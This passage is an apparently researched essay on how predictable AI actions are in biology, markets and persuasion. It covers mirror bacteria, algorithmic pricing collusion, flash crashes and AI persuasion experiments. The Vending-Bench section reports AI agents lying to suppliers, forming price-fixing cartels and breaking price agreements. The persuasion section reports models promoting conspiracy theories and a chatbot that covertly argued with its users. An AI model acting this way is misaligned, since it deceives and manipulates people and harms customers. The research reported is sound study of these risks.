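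So the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. When researchers fix the protein, the cell and the growth medium, an experiment can determine whether the cell grows faster, and only time and money limit how many such questions they can settle. When they leave the surroundings open, a complete list of the protein's uses is probably impossible in principle, because it would need a complete list of surroundings. An agent's supervisors don't need that list if they can find a bound on the harm, but in biology they can seldom prove the bounds they need.

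### Mirror bacteria

Scientists judged that they could not bound the effects of creating mirror bacteria and advised everyone against it. Many molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Nobody has made one, and *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes mirror life as hypothetical.

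A mirror bacterium fed on mirror nutrients should grow just as its natural counterpart does, because reflected chemistry works the same way, apart from differences far too small to matter here. Its interactions with other organisms are less certain. Immune systems, and many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check, recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, and they might fail to recognise reversed ones.

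Mirror life was a known possibility by 1992, when a letter to *Science*, quoted in Smith's *Opening remarks* (2025), warned that it would have "built-in immunity to attack" from normal life. Funders in the US, Europe and China nevertheless supported related projects, some as late as 2019. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an MIT Technology Review article, reports that many researchers who attended a 2019 meeting on the subject had changed their minds by 2024. In December 2024 they published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. In the worst case they described, mirror organisms would spread without predators and evade the defences of people, animals and plants. Some of the signatories had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist.

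Meetings followed in Paris, Manchester and at the US National Academies. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two philanthropic funders said they would not pay for such work, according to the news site ECOticias. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises the US government to start on laws and treaties now because both take a long time, and treats countermeasures as a limited fallback. BBC Science Focus reports that no group is known to be building mirror organisms, and that experts estimate the remaining technical work will take 10 to 30 years.

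There is much less agreement about where to stop. Chemists study mirror-image molecules that can't reproduce because they may make useful medicines. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes an argument over the red lines that reached *Nature*, which published a commentary on whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop at all. A ban on only the finished organism would let the preparatory work continue, but a ban on earlier steps would also prevent some research that carries little danger by itself.

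In 1946, physicists investigated a similar question, whether a thermonuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. Nielsen compares this with the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, whose designers expected 6 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would stay inert. Even a calculation based on well-known physics can leave out a crucial reaction. Nobody has an equation for making such a calculation about mirror bacteria. Biologists would have to estimate how thousands of species would respond to an organism that none of them has encountered, and a test in the open could cause the disaster it was meant to assess.

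Mirror bacteria might starve, since much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them, so the warning doesn't establish that they would be catastrophic. The case for restraint is that nobody has a credible upper limit on the harm, and a self-copying organism may be impossible to recall. Scientists could act on this because they had thought of mirror life decades before anyone could make it. They would not have had that time to respond to an option that first appeared in an AI's output.

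### Scores for four settings

A single score for biology would combine cases as different as a file on a computer and an organism in a river. The scores below are judgements based on the evidence above, using the same three criteria as before.

| Setting | Formal rules | Physical closure | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction on a computer | Medium: a program can list and check sequences, but no rule gives their effects | High while nobody builds the design | Low: people choose what to do with the result |
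| Closed laboratory | Low to medium: protocols and stock lists limit the actions, and experiments reveal the results | Medium: containment limits where effects can go, but surprises still happen inside | Low to medium: staff can make mistakes or carry something out |
| Use in patients | Low: regulations govern what doctors may do but can't define what the drug does | Low: the drug meets a whole body, and bodies differ | Medium to high: expectations affect symptoms, and people miss doses or take other drugs |
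| Release into the environment | Low: permits control who may release what | Very low: organisms reproduce, evolve and meet other species | Medium: people spread organisms and change their behaviour in response |

Even the best of these settings ranks below digital chip design, where software predicts how the finished device will behave within measured margins. A sequence that looks excellent on a computer may still fail, as 269 of the 285 phage genomes did. This kind of surprise is usually harmless, and it stays harmless while the design remains in a file.

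The low score for patients doesn't make medicine the most dangerous setting after release. Doctors can often limit unforeseen harm by watching each patient closely and withdrawing an ordinary drug. A treatment that copies itself, such as a live phage, is harder to withdraw. After a release into a river or a field, the people responsible may not know where the organism is, and it may have changed by the time they find it.

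## Markets: written rules and participants who react

A stock exchange publishes the procedure its computers use to turn orders into trades, so anyone can work out by hand what the next order will do. These rules are nearly as exact as those of chess, but they don't determine how other traders will respond. The results depend largely on those traders' decisions, and increasingly on decisions by software that acts for them.

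### How an exchange matches orders

Most electronic exchanges keep an order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell that are still waiting. Here is a small one:

| Side | Shares | Price | Time of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 500 | $10.03 | 9:30:02 |
| Sell | 200 | $10.01 | 9:30:05 |
| Sell | 100 | $10.01 | 9:30:01 |
| Buy | 300 | $9.99 | 9:30:03 |
| Buy | 400 | $9.98 | 9:30:01 |

The computer fills orders at the best price first and, at equal prices, in the order they arrived. A market order takes the best prices available. Suppose one arrives to buy 400 shares. The buyer gets the 100 shares that were offered first at $10.01, then the other 200 at $10.01, then 100 of those at $10.03. The buyer pays $4,006, or $10.015 a share, and the cheapest share on offer now costs two cents more. With a limit of $10.01, the buyer would have got 300 shares, and the order for the other 100 would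 have stayed in the book as the highest bid.

A trader can enter, change or cancel orders of a few standard types, and the exchange rejects anything else. A program can compute the immediate result of every allowed action.

Whoever is selling the remaining 400 shares at $10.03 may then suspect a large buyer and raise the price. Large buyers therefore split their orders into small pieces, and other traders look for signs of splitting, so a method that hid orders well last year may reveal them now.

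Some strategies work only because other participants react. In "spoofing", a trader enters a large sell order without meaning to sell, waits for other sellers to lower their prices in response, buys from them and cancels the order. Each order and cancellation passes the exchange's checks. US law bans spoofing because of the trader's intention, so the ban is a rule about conduct, like the chess federation's ban on distracting an opponent.

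### Pricing programs that punish a price cut

The best-known experiment on hidden strategies in markets gave each player only 15 possible moves. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. If the firms charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, firm 1 sells to this share of the potential customers:

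*q*₁ = e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 2 stands for the quality of the product, and the 0.25 sets how readily customers switch between firms. The 1 represents customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so firm 1 earns (*p*₁ − 1) × *q*₁. Some examples, per 100 potential customers:

| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
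|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.65 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

When both firms charge 1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone, so economists use this as the competitive benchmark. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. Two separate owners find it hard to stay at 1.92 because, as the last row shows, whoever cuts the price first earns more, at least until the other responds.

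The programs had no access to the demand formula, no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate. Each received both firms' prices from the previous period and its own profit, then chose one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97.

They used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the long-run profit from charging price *a* after seeing the pair of prices *s*. After each period, the program updates one entry:

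new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [profit + 0.95 × best *Q* in the next situation]

The learning rate *α* sets how much weight the latest result gets. The factor 0.95 makes profit one period later count slightly less than profit now. The programs choose prices at random at first, then gradually shift to whichever price has the best estimate.

There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of previous prices, and a strategy specifies one of 15 moves for each pair. There are therefore 15²²⁵, or about 4 × 10²⁶⁴, possible strategies.

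Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, normally until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured the result as

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. Across their settings, Δ averaged between 70% and 90%. In the setting they studied most closely it was 85%, which in the table's units is a profit of about 32 for each firm.

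To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the other responded by cutting its own price about 13%, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. The first program then priced just above its rival. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

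The programs' high prices seem to have depended on the threat of retaliation, which is what economists mean by collusion, rather than on poor learning. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory, which made punishment impossible, profits fell close to the competitive level. Making the programs care much less about the future had a similar effect.

Economists had described such strategies decades earlier, so an expert who saw the price war could recognise its purpose, and this was not strong uncontainability. The details were much harder to foresee. Identical programs settled on different prices in different sessions, and both ended up charging the same constant price in only a little over a quarter of sessions.

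### The same market with language models

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in charge of each firm in almost the same market. The model received its production cost, up to 100 periods of prices and its own results, and text discouraging extremely high prices. Its instructions, written in everyday language, were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also an AI.

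Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods each. One instructed the model to avoid actions that undermine profitability, and the other stated that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. A manager reading them would probably have approved either. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both versions, but they were much higher under the first, and profits there came close to a monopolist's.

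The models also wrote plans for their own later use, and some plans included a warning against starting a price war. These plans had some influence on prices. When Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced the plans with such a warning, the next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Replacing them with a plan to undercut the competitor lowered the price by about as much.

Fish and colleagues tried an obvious remedy. They told the models to prefer early profit to later profit, because in theory a firm that cares less about the future has less reason to fear a price war. The remedy failed, as the average price was 1.685 with the instruction and 1.689 without it.

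In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79 and the profit was 27. Both were still well above competitive levels, but further from monopoly levels than in the original experiment.

The evidence of punishment is weaker than in the earlier experiment. Under the instructions that led to higher prices, a competitor's price cut of 10 cents predicted a response of only about 1 cent in the next period. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, to include any high prices that learning programs reach without people designing them to do so. It is less clear whether the models colluded in the stricter sense, though customers would have paid the same prices in either case.

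Other strategies can emerge when firms choose more than a price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which firms run by language models with persistent memory divided several product markets among themselves without communicating. It also cites a 2026 study by Affonso in which shopping platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping assistants. This was barely possible before people had such assistants, so an older list of market abuses would not have included it.

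### Objections to the experiments, and evidence from petrol stations

The programs in the 2020 experiment took an average of 850,000 periods to settle in a typical setting, or about eight years at five minutes a period. Calvano and colleagues respond that prices began to rise much earlier and that firms could train programs before using them. But training against one opponent transfers badly. When they paired trained programs with new partners, Δ dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time. Slow learning is less of a problem with language models, which are already trained and reached high prices within 300 periods.

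The simulated markets are also very simple. When Calvano and colleagues added competitors, Δ fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Random changes in demand and firms entering and leaving also reduced it, but none of these changes restored full competition. The researchers tested most of these complications separately, while a real market has all of them at once.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also objects that most experiments use nearly identical agents, while real firms have different models, private instructions and unequal information. Fish and colleagues did give the two firms different instructions. Both firms still charged more than the competitive price, but the one that priced lower earned more, so a firm could profit by switching to the more competitive instructions.

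Evidence from real markets is scarcer because firms seldom disclose their pricing software. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. They used sudden changes in pricing behaviour to infer which stations had adopted it. Margins rose at adopting stations that had local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted. Collusion would produce this pattern. Better demand forecasting is a poor explanation because it should also help a station whose rival still sets prices by hand. But the researchers could not observe the software's strategy.

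Financial markets have much shorter periods, so slow learning matters less there. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated speculators who trade through Q-learning programs. Fish and colleagues report that these programs could sustain profits above the competitive level. Collusion is less visible in trading than in a shop. Traders with private information can all buy more slowly than competition would force them to, so others can infer less of what they know from the price.

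### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about half an hour. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's (CFTC) *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects the official findings of the CFTC, which regulates US futures trading, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading. Their main report, published on 30 September, describes how an investment firm started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

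Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 900. If fast traders then pass those contracts back and forth among themselves, volume might reach 30,000 without any new long-term buyer, and the program would sell 2,700 in the next minute. Something like this happened in one 14-second stretch, when high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

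At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped E-mini trades for five seconds. The IFM, a financial education body, explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not complete them. The E-mini had just reached its low for the day and recovered after the pause. Individual shares took longer to recover. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from recent values, some for as little as a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

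In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that no single culprit caused the crash, since bad economic news from Europe had already made buyers scarce. The large sale was a known kind of action, but its effect that day was unknown because it depended on how thousands of other programs would respond to it and to each other. The official account was also incomplete. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing the same contract on the day of the crash, and he later pleaded guilty to spoofing. How much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

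### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 was much easier to explain. Knight, a broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was preparing for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange when a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

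Power Peg divided a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had filled the total. But in 2005, Knight moved the part that counted filled shares and did not retest the rest of Power Peg. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, the server kept sending new orders.

Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others that it had to buy back. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

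Staff had a chance to prevent it. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Staff later tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which then began to fail in the same way.

Nobody at Knight had foreseen this particular chain of mistakes, but the harmful action was already known. An SEC rule adopted in 2010 required brokers to have controls against duplicate orders and orders beyond a preset financial limit. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no software enforced it. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in the agency's first case under the rule.

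In an earlier accident, in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its controls would stop bad orders from any other cause.

### Limits that work without a list of strategies

The SEC's rule requires a broker's software to reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take the customer or the firm past its financial limit, or if its size or price is plainly wrong. Other safeguards stop trading once something has gone wrong. US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, except near the end of the day. If it falls 20%, they close until the next day. These "circuit breakers" halted trading four times in March 2020. European rules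 require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which cancels all their waiting orders at once.

None of these safeguards needs to identify the strategy behind an order. If a firm's holdings and outstanding bets total at most *P*, and prices move against it by at most a fraction *m* before it can get out, then

loss ≤ *P* × *m*

Knight's positions totalled about $6.65 billion, and it lost about 7% of that. If software had capped its positions at $2 million, the same percentage loss would have been around $140,000. The cap would work whether the trades came from a forgotten function from 2003, a clever strategy nobody had thought of, or a typing error.

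The limit *P* is easier to enforce than *m*. A circuit breaker gives people time to think, but the price can open much lower when trading resumes. The count against *P* has to include orders that have been sent but not yet filled, which Knight's position limits left out.

More seriously, the formula bounds only the firm's own loss. Two shops that charge 1.79 when the competitive price is 1.47 would not breach a trading limit, and their customers pay the difference. The large seller in the flash crash wanted to sell all 75,000 contracts, so a limit on the size of its position would have done little to protect anyone else.

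### What officials expect of firms that use AI

Officials have mostly applied existing duties to AI. In a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He added that a company can't claim a serious antitrust programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. A firm that uses a language model may be unable to meet that standard literally, since even the model's developers only partly understand how it works. Nor can the firm replace that understanding by asking the model how it will behave. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not.

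Financial regulators have begun to address AI agents directly. FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority a user meant to give them. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. There is no known case of this, but such a strategy could consist entirely of legal orders and stay within every limit on the firm's own losses.

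### AI agents that run shops

Andon Labs tests what AI agents do with wider commercial freedom. In its Vending-Bench simulation, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. It chooses stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers by email. It is instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise its final bank balance. In another version, several models run competing machines and can write to one another.

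Agents have become much better at running vending machines. *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes an earlier real-world trial in which an AI with $1,000 ruined its business by ordering a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was finishing the simulated year with an average of $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Inc. Claude also deceived other players and, as Futurism reported, formed a cartel to fix prices.

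Later models did not follow a steady trend. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that declined to collude, apparently because it expected a penalty rather than because it thought collusion was wrong. Its successor in the tests, Claude Fable 5, lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to initiate price collusion, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

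In a July 2026 test, three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026). Sol still didn't win the contest, as Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182 (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026).

Human traders have used all of these tricks for centuries, so the trials contain no evidence of strategies that people would fail to recognise. People could not predict, however, which model would use them. Opus 4.8's cleaner record would have been a poor guide to Fable 5's behaviour. The trials may exaggerate the problem, because the instructions were extreme and some models suspected that no real people would be harmed. On the other hand, a simulation can't include every kind of deal available to an agent in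 a real market.

### Scores for three kinds of market work

The scores depend on how much of the market an agent can act on. They are judgements based on the evidence above. "Human involvement" here includes the reactions of software that acts for people.

| Setting | Formal rules | Physical closure | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order execution | High: the exchange defines every order and its immediate result | High most of the time: delays and outages can matter | Medium for small orders, high for large ones |
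| Price setting | Medium: the agent's prices are easy to list, but no rule gives the demand | Medium: weather and shortages affect sales, though an agent that only posts prices has little control over them | High: customers and competitors respond |
| Open-ended dealing | Low: contract and competition law penalise some actions but don't list the possible ones | Low to medium: goods, deliveries and premises are all involved | High: the agent works by persuading people, with few limits on what it may write |

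Order execution has the best-understood options, especially for an agent that handles small orders under an enforced position limit. The limit lets supervisors bound the firm's losses, whereas biologists can rarely bound the harm from a new organism. Price setting involves fewer possible actions but is harder to supervise, because an ordinary-looking sequence of prices can cause harm. In open-ended dealing, a $500 budget limits what the agent can spend but not what it can promise a supplier or how much a lie could harm someone else.

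## Persuasion: no rules and the human mind as the medium

The AI shopkeepers earned part of their money through what they wrote to suppliers and competitors. In persuasion, the AI's whole job is to write to someone, and the result is what that person comes to believe or do. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on more than 100,000 people since 2024, and the methods that worked best were often unexpected.

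### Why persuasion scores lowest

Suppose a charity asks an AI to write to possible donors. Formal rules barely narrow its options, because it can write any sentence. Laws against fraud, threats and misleading advertising penalise some messages, but a lie can still persuade a donor who believes it. A program could list every 50-word message, as it could list every protein of a given length, but there is no rule for working out what effect any of them would have on a reader.

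The effect of a persuasive message depends on the reader's mind, so human involvement is as high as it can be. Nobody has a model that predicts how a particular person will react to a particular sentence. Readers also talk to friends, who may correct the message, laugh at it or pass on a changed version. Traders react to one another too, but largely through orders that an exchange records, while most conversations are not recorded.

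Persuasion is less physically closed than a chatbot's text-only output suggests. The text acts on a brain, whose response may depend on sleep, illness or alcohol, and persuaded people can do physical things. An AI that could talk someone into releasing an organism into a river would gain the options of that domain as well. An agent free to persuade anyone of anything therefore can't score higher on closure than the least closed domain its listeners can reach.

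These scores apply to an AI that writes its own messages. If the AI could only choose among ten messages that the charity's staff had written, the charity could test each one.

### Arguing with people who believe in conspiracies

Before 2024, many psychologists expected facts to have little effect on people who believed in conspiracy theories. A popular explanation was that these beliefs satisfy psychological needs, such as a sense of control, which counterevidence doesn't address. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that earlier attempts had used evidence that was too general.

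Costello and colleagues asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their reasons and rate their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against each person's reasons for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the AI about something else. Belief fell by about 20%, and the drop was still there two months later. A September 2026 correction to the data slightly lowered the number of people in the main analyses, to 2,044, but did not change the 20% figure.

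In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of an AI conversation at a time, in experiments with 2,193 people, to find out which features mattered. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points in the first experiment. Warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presenting the exchange as a debate, or roughly halving the length of the replies made no detectable difference. But when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it used stories and appeals to empathy, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. In the second experiment, a single tailored message worked about four-fifths as well as a whole conversation. The comparisons could easily have missed differences of several points, so some features other than evidence and argument may matter a little.

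The same method can also spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The gap between those two effects could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as effective.

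Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and barely changed its power to argue against them. After a second conversation in which the AI corrected its own false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. GPT-5.2, a later model, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

### Facts against personal data and techniques from psychology

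Much of the public worry about AI persuasion was that an AI could use personal data to tailor its arguments to each person. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 900 people, each of whom debated a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. The same information didn't make human debaters detectably more persuasive.

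Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 with personal data also beat GPT-4 without it. They withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected difference could be due to chance (*P* = 0.07). So the experiment shows that an AI with personal data can beat ordinary people in a debate, but not that the data was the reason.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, far larger test, in which 19 models talked to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Each model received one of eight instructions, several of which came from research on human persuaders. One was deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens without judging and swaps personal experiences with a voter. Another was moral reframing, which means defending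 a policy in terms of values the listener already holds.

An instruction to supply facts and evidence moved opinions the most, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Deep canvassing and moral reframing did worse than the bare instruction. Personal data added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point.

The conspiracy experiments had given researchers some reason to expect that facts would persuade people. The small benefit from personal data was much less expected, as was the finding that techniques with a good record among human canvassers made an AI less persuasive.

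When one version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, it became more persuasive even though the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of producing many claims quickly.

### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

These results left open whether an AI could beat people who persuade for a living or compete at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether a person or an AI was writing to them.

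| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. After the coaching, they used more facts, but their results did not improve by a statistically significant amount. None of the 275 people scored higher than the AI's average.

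The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The cap is a little like a trading limit, because it reduced the AI's effect without anyone needing to identify or forbid a particular argument.

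In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Facts are the leading method for changing opinions, but they worked less well than other methods when the goal was action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by an average of 19.7 percentage points. Facts about the issue came last of eight strategies, at 16.2 points, and a strategy that let the AI combine all the methods came first, at 23.7.

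The size of an AI's effect on opinions did not predict its effect on whether people signed the petition. The conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who had disagreed with the petition, but most of the signatures they produced came from people who already supported it.

### The argument for hidden options

Yudkowsky expects strong uncontainability in human psychology partly because many of the ways people have already found to affect the mind were surprising. For example, in 1963 the psychologist Stanley Milgram reported that 26 of 40 volunteers had followed an experimenter's spoken instructions to give a stranger what they believed were 450-volt electric shocks. Psychiatrists he asked to predict the result expected about one person in a thousand to go that far.

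But the record of surprising psychological effects is less reliable than it once seemed. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported the results of repeating 100 published psychology experiments. Almost all the originals had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repetitions did. Some of the surprising effects were probably never real, which weakens the case for expecting many more.

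The AI experiments also show little sign of strong uncontainability. The AI beat the debaters by making many relevant claims very fast, a tactic any debate coach would understand. The debaters could see exactly what the AI would have written, but they could not produce it in time.

However, most of the experiments compared only strategies taken from existing theories, so the researchers had little chance of discovering an unknown one.

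The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues included the nearest thing to an open search. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model. It also increased the number of claims in the replies, which was already a known method of persuasion.

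Choosing among a dozen replies is a very short search. Thompson's program tested about 250,000 candidate circuits, at five seconds each. Testing a persuasive message takes several minutes of a person's time, and that person usually has to be paid. Companies with popular chatbots avoid this difficulty because their users test messages for free.

### The argument that people are hard to persuade

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are not gullible. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and give more weight to good reasons than to bad ones. On his account, mass propaganda usually fails unless its audience already leans toward its message.

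Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that the average persuasive effect of campaign contact in US general elections was zero. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested political advertisements in 59 experiments and found that an advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. They object that many persuasion tests ask participants for something that requires no sacrifice, so success in them is weak evidence about the dangerous cases.

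The best test of everyday influence so far supports the sceptics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot similar to popular commercial ones and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Some of the other participants went eight weeks without this treatment and then had one conversation in which the AI openly argued with them.

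The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would have meant shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The researchers had expected almost everyone in the hidden group to encounter the arguments. After five weeks only a third had, so they added economic news and suggested topics to every participant's screen, which raised the share to 60%. Even among people who encountered the arguments, the estimated effect was only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. A passing remark contained about 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open chat. Users in the hidden group were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

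A company might achieve more by training a model specifically for persuasion than with the short instruction in this experiment, but it would then be easier to catch.

These experiments only partly support Mercier's view. People responded to reasons, as he would expect, and an AI without facts had little success against conspiracy beliefs. But people were poor at telling true reasons from false ones. In the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied.

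Mercier could reply that people check more carefully when something depends on it. The 2026 conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues offer slight support for this. Participants wrote mock social media posts, and an AI that argued against a conspiracy greatly improved the posts, while one that argued for it changed them little. People may be more reluctant to share a false belief than to report it in a survey.

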